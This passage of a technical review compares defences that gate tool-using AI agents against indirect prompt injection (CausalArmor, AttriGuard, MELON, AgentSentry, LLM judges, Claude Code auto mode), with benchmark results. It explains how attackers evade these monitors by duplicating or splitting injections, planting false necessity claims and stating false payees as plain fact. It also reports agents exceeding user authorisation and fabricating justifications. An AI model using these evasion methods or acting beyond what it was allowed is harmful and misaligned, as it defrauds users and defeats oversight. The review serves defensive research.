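The default margin is zero, so a span is flagged when it influenced the action more than the request did. A large positive margin flags every span, and a large negative one flags none. Kim and colleagues do not treat a low score for the request as an alarm by itself, because a confused agent may also lose track of the request without any outside text controlling it. In the invoice example, the request scored 0.69, the web page 0.03 and the second email 4.1, so only the email would be flagged.

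Longer outputs tend to produce larger differences in log probability, so CausalArmor divides each score by the number of tokens in the agent's output. It divides the span's score and the request's score by the same number, so the correction has no effect when the margin is zero.

A second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then rewrites the flagged span. It receives the user's request and the name of the tool involved, and its task is to remove instructions and keep relevant facts. CausalArmor also replaces any reasoning the agent wrote after the first flagged span with a placeholder. The agent then generates a new action, which runs without a second check.

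Kim and colleagues give an example of why CausalArmor also hides the agent's earlier reasoning. A user asked an agent to act on a landlord's notice about a rent increase, and the notice contained an injection that presented a payment as necessary to open the full document. The agent accepted this in its reasoning. When only the notice was cleaned, the agent read that reasoning again and still sent the money. When CausalArmor hid the reasoning as well, the agent returned to the user's request about the rent. Across all their tests, attacks succeeded in 0.29% of cases with this step and 1.75% without it.

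### CausalArmor's results

Kim and colleagues tested three agents on AgentDojo. With the benchmark's standard attack, the results were:

| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CausalArmor | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 32.47% | 0.62% | 53.61% | 56.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.32% | 0.00% | 89.44% | 82.47% |
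| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.06% | 0.11% | 92.78% | 86.60% |

Gemini-3-Pro also wrote two new attack templates based on where the standard one failed. The more effective one raised the attack success rate against an undefended Claude to 18.97%, and CausalArmor reduced it to 0.46%.

The two stronger models already resisted most of the standard attacks, so the gate had little left to prevent, and it lowered their utility by six or seven points. PromptArmor, which has a language model clean every tool result, also held the attack success rate on Gemini-3-Pro to 0.11%, but it reduced benign utility further, to 77.32%. On harmless tasks, CausalArmor added 22% to 30% to the running time, depending on the model, while PromptArmor added 78% to 144%.

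A harder test used DoomArena, a framework in which a language model plays the attacker. The agent worked as a shop assistant on 115 tasks, and the attacker could read its conversation with the customer and rewrite the product catalogue. Attacks on Gemini-3-Pro succeeded in 88.87% of cases without a defence and 3.65% with CausalArmor, which reduced benign utility only from 73.57% to 70.96%. The text filter PIGuard lowered the attack success rate to 5.57% but reduced benign utility to 55.13%.

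Kim and colleagues call this attacker adaptive because it tailors its text to the conversation. But the attacker did not use CausalArmor's scores to develop that text, so the 3.65% does not measure how the gate would perform against someone trying to keep those scores low. Even when the attacks failed, the customers did not get what they wanted, because the attacker could delete information the task required, which made the task impossible under any defence.

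*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reran CausalArmor on a newer version of AgentDojo with three other models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max). On average, about 12% to 13% of attacks succeeded, and the gate intervened in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks. An intervention usually means rewriting a span rather than refusing a request, so fewer harmless tasks failed because of the gate than those intervention rates suggest. On GPT-4o, CausalArmor intervened in 58% of harmless tasks, but the share completed fell by only seven percentage points.

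These numbers come from a group with a competing system, and two of the three models are old, but the gap between less than 1% and about 12% is too large to ignore. The models, attacks and implementation details all differed, and any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

### Two causes that are each sufficient

Deleting inputs one at a time fails to identify what caused an action when either of two inputs would have been enough to cause it. Similarly, if two fires reach a house and either would have destroyed it, removing one does not save the house, so testing each fire this way would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

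Suppose a thief's instructions reach the agent in both an email and a web page, and either is enough to make it propose the transfer:

| Input | Probability of the transfer |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 |
| Everything except the email | 0.90 |
| Everything except the web page | 0.90 |
| Everything except both | 0.01 |
| Everything except the user's request | 0.60 |

The email and the web page each score log(0.90/0.90) = 0 when deleted alone, and the request scores log(0.90/0.60) = 0.41. CausalArmor would flag nothing, although deleting both the email and the web page lowers the transfer's probability from 0.90 to 0.01, a score of log(0.90/0.01) = 4.5.

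Shapley values, which come from game theory, also reveal the problem. They average a span's effect over every order in which the spans could be added to the input. With the user's request always present, adding the email first raises the log probability by 4.5, and adding it after the web page has no effect. The email's Shapley value is therefore (4.5 + 0)/2 = 2.25, and so is the web page's. Both are well above the request's 0.41.

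A larger margin would not solve this. Any margin above 0.41 flags the email and the web page, but it also flags every harmless span that scores 0. The gate would then clean everything, which CausalArmor was designed to avoid.

An attacker might instead divide the instructions, so that the transfer becomes likely only if the agent reads both parts. The scores for the two cases are:

| Test | Either span is enough | Both spans are needed |
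|---|---|---|
| Delete one span | 0 | 4.5 |
| Delete both spans | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Shapley value of each span | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Deleting one piece of the input at a time easily finds an injection that is split into necessary parts, because each part gets a high score. An attacker can hide an injection from this test by repeating it, since deleting one copy leaves the others in place.

Kim and colleagues warn that attackers may spread influence across several spans to lower each one's score. They consider this difficult in practice because an attack usually needs one decisive passage that turns the earlier preparation into a command. That passage received a high score in the multi-step AgentDojo attacks they examined. Their argument is good for divided instructions, but it does not cover attacks that contain two copies of the decisive passage, and they do not report results for copies separately.

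The result depends on how the gate divides the input. CausalArmor treats each tool result as one span, so if a single inbox search returns two copies of an injection, it deletes them together and measures their full effect. Copies in an email and a web page would count as separate spans because they arrive through different tools.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, July 2026) shows how a method that examines one source at a time can miss dependence on several. Luo and Peng investigated whether agents answer test questions correctly because they found the answer during the test. In one experiment, they split the answer between two sources, one containing a code word and the other the value it stood for, so that neither was sufficient alone. They compared these runs with runs in which the second source gave a wrong value.

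With the correct value, Llama-3.1-8B agents were right 11.8 percentage points more often and Qwen2.5-32B agents 14.6 points more often, so their success depended on the planted information. Luo and Peng also tested a detector that looks for a single source sharing many words with both the question and the agent's answer. When one source contained the whole answer, the detector's AUROC was 0.93 for Llama and 0.97 for Qwen. When the answer was split, the AUROC fell to 0.38 and 0.14, so the detector tended to rank the dependent answers as less suspicious than the independent ones.

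This experiment shows that real agents combine sources in ways that a source-by-source check can miss. It does not show that deletion attribution would fail, because the detector compares words and deletes nothing. Both sources were also needed, and single deletion handles that case well. The experiment covers only 36 questions and two models from 2024.

Testing groups of spans is the obvious remedy, but the number of versions to score grows quickly. For n spans, CausalArmor scores n + 2 versions of the input: the full input, one without the request, and one for each span with only that span removed. With 20 spans, that is 22 versions. Testing every pair adds 190, and testing every possible group takes about a million. Testing pairs would also miss an injection that appears in three spans. As future work, Kim and colleagues suggest group tests and approximate Shapley values, which need only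 a sample of the groups.

An additional test that takes less compute is to check what each span does when it is the only untrusted one present. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea to trace poisoned documents after a question-answering system gives a wrong answer. The method reruns the question with different groups of documents to see which reproduce the error, then scores each document partly by how much it contributes to the wrong answer when included.

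In the example with two copies, the email alone would raise the transfer's probability from 0.01 to 0.90 and score 4.5. Adding spans one at a time therefore detects copied instructions, and deleting them one at a time detects instructions divided across spans. But neither test works if the attacker uses three spans and any two are enough to cause the action, because removing one leaves two that still cause it, and adding one alone has no effect.

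### Rewriting instead of deleting

AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, edits all the outside text at once, so it does not have to choose which spans to group. The edits are meant to remove the text's power to direct the agent while keeping the information in it. Deleting all the text would remove the contractor's account number along with any injection, and even a legitimate payment would fail the test.

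When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard goes through four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the outside text. It turns code-like structures into ordinary prose, and turns commands into reports of what the text says. A stricter setting also removes claims that one action is necessary for another.
2. The same agent chooses its next action again, with the original request and the rewritten text.
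3. AttriGuard checks whether the proposed call survives, meaning that it appears again in this rerun. If the function is the same but the arguments differ, a language-model judge decides whether the difference is acceptable.
4. If the call does not survive, AttriGuard blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

The rerun keeps all the agent's past actions unchanged, so most differences at the current step come from the rewritten text. If the agent restarted the whole task, small differences in planning would accumulate, and a legitimate call might not appear simply because the agent had taken another route.

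In principle, He and colleagues want to measure

log P(call | original text) − log P(call | rewritten text)

This is the deletion score, but with the input rewritten instead of removed. Closed models do not expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks only whether the call appears again, which gives less information. A call whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60 will usually appear again, as it would if the probability had not fallen.

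AttriGuard's rerun keeps past actions fixed, which may also create a weakness because those actions can include reasoning that the agent wrote between calls. Kim and colleagues found that such reasoning can restart an attack even after the text that caused it has been cleaned. If an injection has already entered the agent's reasoning, the agent might still make the harmful call in the rerun.

### AttriGuard's results

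He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four static attacks, after removing the cases their defence does not aim to cover. No attack succeeded on either Gemini-2.5-Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Benign utility rose from 57.61% to 67.39% on Gemini and fell from 59.78% to 54.35% on Llama. CaMeL, which plans the task before reading any outside text, was the only other defence that stopped every attack on both models, but its benign utility was below 40%.

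The fall on Llama came largely from travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, and each legitimate call has to pass its own test. If each call had an independent 2% chance of failing by accident, an 18-call task would have about a 30% chance of losing at least one.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, AttriGuard reduced the average attack success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 88% to 40%. He et al. attribute most of the remaining successes to test cases in which the user's own request calls for the sensitive tool, and AttriGuard is meant to allow such calls.

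They also removed or changed parts of the system, using GPT-4.1-mini and an attack that names the available tools:

| Version | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AttriGuard | 70.59% | 0.00% |
| Rewrites only code-like structures | 76.47% | 12.17% |
| Also removes claims of necessity | 67.65% | 0.00% |
| Requires identical arguments, with no judge | 64.71% | 0.00% |
| Agent acts directly on the rewritten text | 61.76% | 0.00% |

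The second row shows that turning commands into reports provides much of the protection. AttriGuard keeps the original text for acting and uses the rewritten text only for checking. This is because an agent that sees only the rewritten text, as in the last row, is just as secure in this test but loses details it needs for its work.

Rewriting and rerunning raised the average task time during attacks from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama. CaMeL took 165 seconds on Gemini and 105 on Llama.

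He and colleagues then gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence. An automated search made up to 200 attempts on each of 61 AgentDojo cases, and could see which calls the defence had blocked. These are the shares of cases in which it eventually succeeded:

| Defence | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 81.97% | – |
| PIGuard | 52.46% | 55.74% |
| PromptArmor | 29.51% | 40.98% |
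| MetaSecAlign | – | 24.59% |
| AttriGuard | 6.56% | 9.84% |

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist injections. These defences had each let through at most 5% of static attacks on the same cases. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini increased the attack success rate against MELON to 90.16% but did not change the rate against AttriGuard.

AttriGuard's figures are imprecise because they correspond to only four and six successful cases. They also come from the stricter rewriting setting, while the main utility results use the standard one, so an operator who wants the tested protection should expect somewhat lower utility than those results show.

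All the successful attacks on AttriGuard tried to make the agent visit a particular website. The search succeeded by dropping the command and leaving a hint that more information was available there. Visiting a website can be a reasonable part of many tasks, so the hint worked without the kind of influence that AttriGuard removes, and the agent still visited the site after AttriGuard rewrote the input.

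In the rerun by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, static attacks got past AttriGuard in 1.5% to 7.3% of cases on average, and AttriGuard intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. It was still the best of the earlier defences at completing users' tasks during attacks.

### MELON and the missing request

MELON also reruns the agent, but it hides the user's request instead of changing the outside text. If the agent makes the same tool calls without the request, something else is probably directing it. In terms of deletion scores, MELON looks for actions that the request almost doesn't influence.

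This works in the example with two copies of an injection. The transfer still has a probability of 0.60 without the request, so it would probably appear again, and MELON would then flag the injection that CausalArmor missed.

An injected action can escape MELON if it also depends on the user's request, because removing the request then removes the action too. He and colleagues do not say whether their search defeated MELON this way, but it would explain why MELON did so badly against the search when no static attack had succeeded on the same cases.

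The same dependence can weaken CausalArmor's comparison. If the transfer has a probability of 0.90 with everything present and 0.01 when either the request or the email is removed, both inputs score 4.5. The email's score does not exceed the request's, so CausalArmor does not flag the email at a margin of zero. Legitimate payments often depend on two inputs too, since the agent needs both the user's instruction to pay and the contractor's account number.

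### AgentSentry's four reruns

AgentSentry combines changes to the request with changes to the outside text. After each tool result, it compares the agent's next action under four conditions:

| | Original outside text | Cleaned outside text |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The action the agent is about to take | Does the action survive? |
| Probe in place of the request | The action the text is trying to cause | Does that action survive? |

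The probe is a fixed prompt that asks the model to find passages that try to control the agent, copy them, and state what action they would lead to. AgentSentry deletes those passages to make the cleaned text. It raises an alarm if the agent's pending action disappears after the cleaning, with the user's request still in place, and the action found by the probe does too. It then lets the agent continue from the cleaned text.

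Requiring both changes makes the test more selective than AttriGuard's, which can block a legitimate call just because the rewriting changed it. AgentSentry also checks for trends over three successive tool results and for actions that match one the probe found earlier. These checks are meant to catch injections that the agent reads at one step and obeys several steps later.

AgentSentry can remove an injected passage only if the probe gets the model to identify it. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues replaced the probe with weaker alternatives, attack success in one set of tasks rose from zero to about 20%, close to the rate without cleaning.

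With the full system, none of the 949 attacks succeeded on any of the three models, and AgentSentry intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. In a set of 560 attacked office tasks, the agent completed 92% of the users' requests when it continued from cleaned text, compared with 55% when the system stopped at each alarm. On harmless tasks, the average time rose from 17 to 38 seconds.

Attacks were harder to stop in longer tasks. In 96 workflows where the injection took effect after a delay, passed through the agent's memory or was spread over several sources, 11 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry, 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. 32 succeeded against MELON, but only because it also withheld messages that users had asked the agent to send. AttriGuard's result fits the concern about reasoning left in the replayed history, although the experiment did not isolate that cause.

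The final test used 36 attacks aimed at particular parts of AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, AgentSentry stopped 17. In the other two, the outside text gave a false recipient as an ordinary fact, with no command for AgentSentry to find and remove.

Invoice fraud might work the same way. If the user has already asked the agent to pay a contractor, an email that gives a new account number does not need to contain an instruction. AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to preserve the number, so the agent would probably make the same transfer in the rerun. CausalArmor might flag the email for its influence on the transfer, but the cleaning model is supposed to keep relevant facts, which could include the account number. None of the three systems checks whether the account belongs to the contractor.

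### Scores from a proxy model

CausalArmor computes its scores on a proxy model, Gemma-3-12B by default. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes this approach, in which a large model writes the response and a smaller one computes how probable that response is with and without each source.

*AttriBoT* reports a high correlation between the deletion scores of a large model and those of a small model from the same family. Kim and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.94 for models that differ tenfold in size. But even if the correlation is high across many ordinary spans, the small model's scores can still be wrong on the few spans that matter to a gate.

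Suppose an injected email makes the agent likely to attempt the transfer but has little effect on the proxy. Removing the email lowers the agent's probability of making the transfer from 0.90 to 0.01, a score of 4.5. The proxy assigns the transfer a low probability whatever the input: 0.020 with everything present, 0.010 without the email and 0.008 without the request. On the proxy, the email scores 0.69 and the request 0.92, so the gate allows the transfer because the request scores higher.

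Kim and colleagues tested proxies of several sizes from the Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with Gemini-3-Pro as the agent. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. Gemma, which comes from the same company as Gemini, gave the best balance of speed and security. Gemini does not provide the probabilities needed to compare its scores with a proxy's, so the experiment measured only how many attacks the gate stopped. The attacks were not designed to exploit differences between the proxy and the agent.

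AttriGuard and AgentSentry avoid this problem by rerunning the model that acts, but the reruns are not perfectly repeatable. He et al. saw occasional differences even with settings meant to remove randomness, and suspect that providers send requests to different versions of their systems. AttriGuard also relies on a second model to rewrite and judge. Weaker models in that role reduced utility and occasionally let an attack through, although Gemma-3-12B performed about as well as small commercial models.

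Kim and colleagues recommend that operators keep the proxy secret or change it regularly, since an attacker who knows it can refine an injection against it in private. The proxy may not stay secret for long, because their results support using one with at least 12 billion parameters from the agent's model family, and an attacker could try each of the few public models that fit.

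## Judges, self-explanations and citations as attribution

A language model can state in words which span caused an action. In the invoice example, a separate judge could read the inbox and the proposed transfer and name the second email as the source of the account number. The agent could also explain itself, for instance by writing that it chose this account because the contractor has changed banks. Or it could cite a particular email as the source of the account number in its report to the user.

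A model writes all of these token by token, and nothing in that process makes them match what happened when the agent chose the transfer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, they can be plausible without being faithful. Readers may still believe them. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) cites research in which even misleading explanations increased people's trust in AI outputs.

### Judges that trace dependencies

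RTBAS can use a judge instead of its attention classifier. Zhong and colleagues put numbered markers around each span of the agent's history and give the judge its instructions before and after the history. The judge must answer through a tool call with a fixed format, so software can read the numbers of the relevant spans.

The judge runs before the agent writes its next message, so it predicts which spans the next step will need. The attention classifier instead scores a draft of the message. A judge might correctly decide that paying the invoice requires the contractor's email when the agent was about to follow the thief's email. RTBAS partly enforces the judge's prediction by masking the other spans before the agent acts.

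Zhong and colleagues compared the two methods on 37 tasks involving private data, such as card numbers and past orders, with no attacker. They recorded how often each method identified exactly the categories of private data that a tool call used, and how often it asked for confirmation at the wrong times:

| Method | Exact categories | Unnecessary confirmation | Missed confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
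| Judge | 70.0% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| Attention classifier | 57.3% | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| Assume every call uses all private data | 56.7% | 29.7% | 0% |

The attention classifier identified the categories hardly more often than the method that assumes everything is relevant, while the judge did clearly better. The difference in unnecessary confirmations was small, at three tasks versus six. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the judge benefits from reasoning in writing before it answers, especially on unfamiliar tasks. The judge was slightly slower than the attention classifier, averaging 9.7 seconds per banking task compared with 8.7. An undefended agent averaged 4.4 seconds.

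The researchers labeled the correct answers in this test themselves, so the 70% measures agreement with human judgment, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A person can usually tell where the agent got a card number that appears in only one place, but it is much harder to tell why the agent decided to make a payment at all.

AGENTARMOR asks its judge more detailed questions. For each tool call, the judge receives all earlier prompts and tool results, and any reasoning the agent wrote about the call. It returns a list of sources and a rationale. Wang and colleagues distinguish the sources that led the agent to choose a tool from those that supplied each argument, a difference that a single score per span cannot represent. In the invoice example, the user's request might account for the choice of "send money" and the second email for the account number.

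AGENTARMOR turns the answers into a graph and passes trust levels along its connections. An argument with several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one. So if the judge misses the email, the account number can appear to come only from the trusted request.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AGENTARMOR stopped 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and wrongly stopped 2% of harmless runs. For attacks of one type, called "direct", the figure was only 40%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cases where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document. AGENTARMOR trusts such documents by default, so a better judge would not have helped in those cases. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the judge's lists of sources were correct, but they acknowledge that its reasoning may be wrong and that attackers could exploit this. Building the graph,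 which relies on the judge, took about 70% of the running time.

### When the judge reads the attacker's text

A judge that traces dependencies has to read the spans it is choosing between, including the thief's email. The email could mislead the judge with or without an instruction addressed to it. He et al. warn that an attacker can plant a reason that makes an action look necessary for the user's task. Suppose the email states that the contractor's old account has closed and that only a transfer to the new one will settle the invoice. A judge that believes this would conclude that the transfer serves the user's request. The same false statement could mislead both the agent and the judge, so the judge's approval would add little evidence that the action is safe.

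He and colleagues do not measure how often planted reasons mislead a judge that traces dependencies. Their closest evidence is that adaptive attacks in their tests often defeated PromptArmor, whose cleaning model also reads the outside text. One injection got past PromptArmor because it read like a routine company procedure.

There is more research on judges that grade or compare texts. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which adding short phrases to a text reliably raised its score, whatever its quality. In other experiments, on five models and four tasks, attacks on the judge's standing instructions worked better than attacks through the text under review, by 15 percentage points on average. The sender of an email can attack only through the text under review.

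*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes attacks that give the judge a command from attacks that change its verdict through the content alone. Filters can recognise many commands by their wording, but detecting content-only attacks requires comparing the verdicts of several models. This comparison would not help if the same false statement changed all the verdicts in the same way.

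A judge's robustness to attack also depends on how its prompt is worded. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found substantial variation between prompt templates, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a difference of up to 40 percentage points, citing a benchmark of 15 attacks on 12 models. An operator who changes a judge's prompt therefore needs to retest the judge. These effects may be larger or smaller for a judge that gates tool calls, because it makes a narrower decision than a grader does.

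### Agents explaining their own actions

An injection that has misled an agent is still in the agent's input when the agent explains what it did. He et al. argue that a compromised agent can invent a justification afterwards, and they reject self-explanation as a basis for a gate.

A faithful explanation could also mislead a gate. In Kim and colleagues' rent example, the agent's reasoning repeated the injected claim that a payment was necessary, and that claim may really have been why the agent tried to pay. If so, a judge that read the reasoning would see the agent's true reason, but the attacker had supplied it.

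Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this judge was worse at catching actions the user had not authorised when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent more room to influence the verdict. It gives no figure for the decline. It also added the messages and tool results together, so the agent's explanations may have caused only part of the decline.

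This comparison measures whether explanations help a judge, not whether they are faithful. A researcher could test faithfulness by deleting the span that the agent names as its reason and checking whether the action disappears. Neither He and colleagues nor Anthropic reports such a test. Van Dort and Heuss cite earlier studies in which models' stated reasons did not match how they reached their outputs. They also examined whether citations, a very short form of self-explanation, are faithful.

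### Citations and the deletion check

A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model used the source to produce the claim. Van Dort and Heuss give an example of a correct but unfaithful citation, in which a model states a drug interaction it learned in training and cites a document that happens to confirm it.

Researchers studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, decides whether to cite. The model answered each simple factual question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's preference for adding a citation. Many parts of the model contributed to this preference. An important early step was detecting that the question and the document mentioned the same thing, such as a country. The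 model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences.

van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model can choose its citation through a process that runs alongside the one that produces its answer. When they strengthened the parts involved in citing by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers remained about as accurate. This shows that citing can change while answering stays the same, at least in this model. It does not show how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

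Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, got models to credit trusted sources that had not produced their answers. Guo also tested a way to detect this by deletion. It reruns the model without each source in turn and measures how much the probabilities of its possible answers change:

influence of a source = KL(answers with all sources ‖ answers without that source)

Here KL compares the two sets of probabilities, leaving out the citation marks themselves. The check then computes

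gap = largest influence of any source − influence of the cited source

If the most influential source has an influence of 4.0 and the cited one has 0.2, the gap is 3.8. If the cited source is the most influential, the gap is zero. The check flags an answer when the gap exceeds a threshold. Guo set the threshold so that 95% of answers produced without an attack would pass, and for the main model it was zero. After flagging an answer, the system removes the most influential source and has the model answer again.

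Guo tested three attacks on 100 questions each. Recall is the share of false credits that the check flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of other answers with citations that it flagged:

| Attacker's text | False credits | Recall | False-positive rate | False credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an explicit instruction | 13 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 3 |
| Resembles ordinary reference material | 13 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 7 |
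| States false evidence | 6 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 4 |

Each recall figure is imprecise because there were so few false credits; the 0.46 is six out of 13. In the other seven cases, the cited source was the most influential one, so the gap was zero, even though that source did not support the wrong answer. Deletion measures whether a source changed the answer, and a source can do that without supporting it. Guo also had a separate language model judge whether each cited source supported the claim, but it rejected 59% of the citations in answers produced without an attack.

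Calibration failed on models that cite heavily. The threshold that 95% of clean answers stayed below was 101.8 for Qwen3-4B and 14.7 for Phi-4-mini. The check caught no false credits at those thresholds, and lowering the threshold to zero produced false-positive rates of 0.28 to 0.45. On these models, the cited source was often not the most influential one even without an attacker. The check therefore works best on models whose ordinary citations are faithful, and an operator should measure the gap on clean answers before relying on it.

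An attacker who knew about the check raised the number of false credits from 13 to 21 per 100 questions. The check caught about the same share as before (43% instead of 46%), so it missed about 12 per 100 questions, compared with seven before.

### Hiding untrusted text from the judge

One way to keep an email from influencing the judge is to withhold it. AttriGuard's judge receives only the user's request, the proposed tool call and the competing calls from the replay. Adding the tools' documentation and the history of earlier calls gave no consistent improvement in the AttriGuard experiments. In these tests, the judge mainly prevented false alarms.

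Google uses a similar design for the browser agent in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal and can veto those that don't. The Critic receives information about the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. After a veto, the agent makes a new plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Parker acknowledges that the Critic has less context than the model that plans the actions, but argues that its job is simpler. He gives no accuracy figures.

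Anthropic does give figures for auto mode, whose judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Many routine actions, such as reading files, go ahead without it. For the rest, a fast first stage answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons in writing and makes the final decision. The results were:

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
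|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 real actions came from sessions in which the agent tried to help but did more than the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Hiding untrusted text does not prevent this kind of mistake, because the judge has misinterpreted the user's own words.

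The judge still needs the user's messages. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, the judge missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the judge with people. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In a separate evaluation, none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode or other added safeguards, so this result is weak evidence of the judge's effectiveness.

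Hiding tool results from the judge does not remove all of the attacker's influence, because the judge may still read tool calls that contain text copied from an untrusted source, such as the description on a payment. Delegation can also let an attacker's task through. When one agent gives a task to another, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so a task the user never wanted can look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the judge check each task when an agent delegates it, and again when the results come back.

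### What a shielded judge cannot assess

A judge that is not given the emails cannot determine which one caused an action. It can only assess whether the action fits the user's request, which is not attribution. AttriGuard still performs attribution through its replay, but Chrome's Critic and Anthropic's judge do not.

In the invoice example, a transfer to the contractor and a transfer to the thief both fit the request. The calls differ only in the account number, which the user never mentioned. If AttriGuard's replay produces a different number, its judge has no evidence about which is correct.

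Anthropic describes the same limitation for coding tasks. If the user never named the specific job on a computing cluster, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up. One response is to block any action that relies on an important detail the agent chose itself, and auto mode does block an agent that guesses which job the user wants to cancel. For payments, this rule would hold up every invoice whose account number came from an email. Chrome's agent goes further and is meant to ask the user before completing any payment.

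*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general form of the problem. A judge limited to the material it receives cannot obtain missing evidence, such as the current state of a file or a fact from an outside reference. The survey covers judges that use tools to gather such evidence before deciding. The source of the evidence matters for a gate, because a judge that visits a website to confirm the account number may read text that the attacker wrote. A list of accounts the user has paid before would be safer, provided it left out the payment descriptions, which other people can write.

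Anthropic's experience suggests that giving a judge carefully chosen facts can help it catch attacks. In a trial with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic tested the judge on synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding work. It then gave the judge rules for handling data and more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. The share of attacks the judge missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the judge caught about half of those it had missed before, but it also missed about 2% of those it had caught.

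A payment gate could similarly include in its judge's input whether the user has paid an account before. This would draw attention to the thief's account, but also to a genuine new account if the contractor had changed banks. The judge would still need independent evidence of who owns the account.

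## What changes when a score decides instead of explains

The third premise of the argument for gating is that influence distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones. Suppose a faithful attribution shows that an email caused the agent to propose a money transfer. An engineer debugging the agent may need to know nothing more. A gate must also determine whether the email should have been allowed to cause the transfer, which depends on what the user wanted, and it must do so while attackers try to get transfers through it.

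### Influence, control and permission

A span influences an action if removing the span would make the action more or less likely. It controls part of the action, such as the amount or the payee, if its content settles that part. It has permission if the user, or someone else with the authority, agreed that this source should settle it. Three documents in the invoice example might differ like this:

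| Document | Effect on the payment | Influence | Control | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the invoice is overdue | Makes the agent more likely to pay | Yes | No | Not needed |
| The contractor's invoice | Supplies the amount | Yes | Over the amount | Yes |
| The thief's email | Supplies the payee | Yes | Over the payee | No |

The invoice and the thief's email would get high deletion scores, because the agent needed both to propose this exact transfer.

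*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) separates two kinds of influence that a single score adds together. A value link connects an action to a source that supplied its content, while a decision link connects the action to a source the agent used to choose or justify it. Separating them helps when an injection makes the agent do something new, but it does not distinguish the contractor from the thief, since both supply an account number.

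*Conflux* (2026), an access control design for agents, treats influence as an input to the permission check: "Influence records a provenance contribution, not a permission." *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect injection as a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. On this view, a defence should limit the authority that untrusted text can cause the agent to use, as well as try to block the text.

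### The same payment with the account number in a different place

*Influence Is Not Authority* tests the premise with 24 matched cases. For example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. In one version the request contains Alice's account number, and in the other the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The user has authorised the same payment in both. The paper scores the actions with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's comparison between the request and the outside text, computed on Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B.

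Moving the value from the request to the tool was harmless, but it made the action's score more attack-like in all 24 cases, on both models. A second test kept the tool but changed the action to one the user had not authorised, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice. This also made the score more attack-like on average, so the score does contain information about attacks. But the unauthorised change moved the score by only 0.53 on Llama and 0.46 on Gemma, compared with 1.18 and 1.01 for the harmless change.

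No threshold separated the authorised actions from the unauthorised ones:

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised actions flagged at a margin of zero | 62.5% | 72.9% |
| Unauthorised actions flagged at a margin of zero | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| Unauthorised actions flagged at a threshold with no false alarms | 25.0% | 37.5% |

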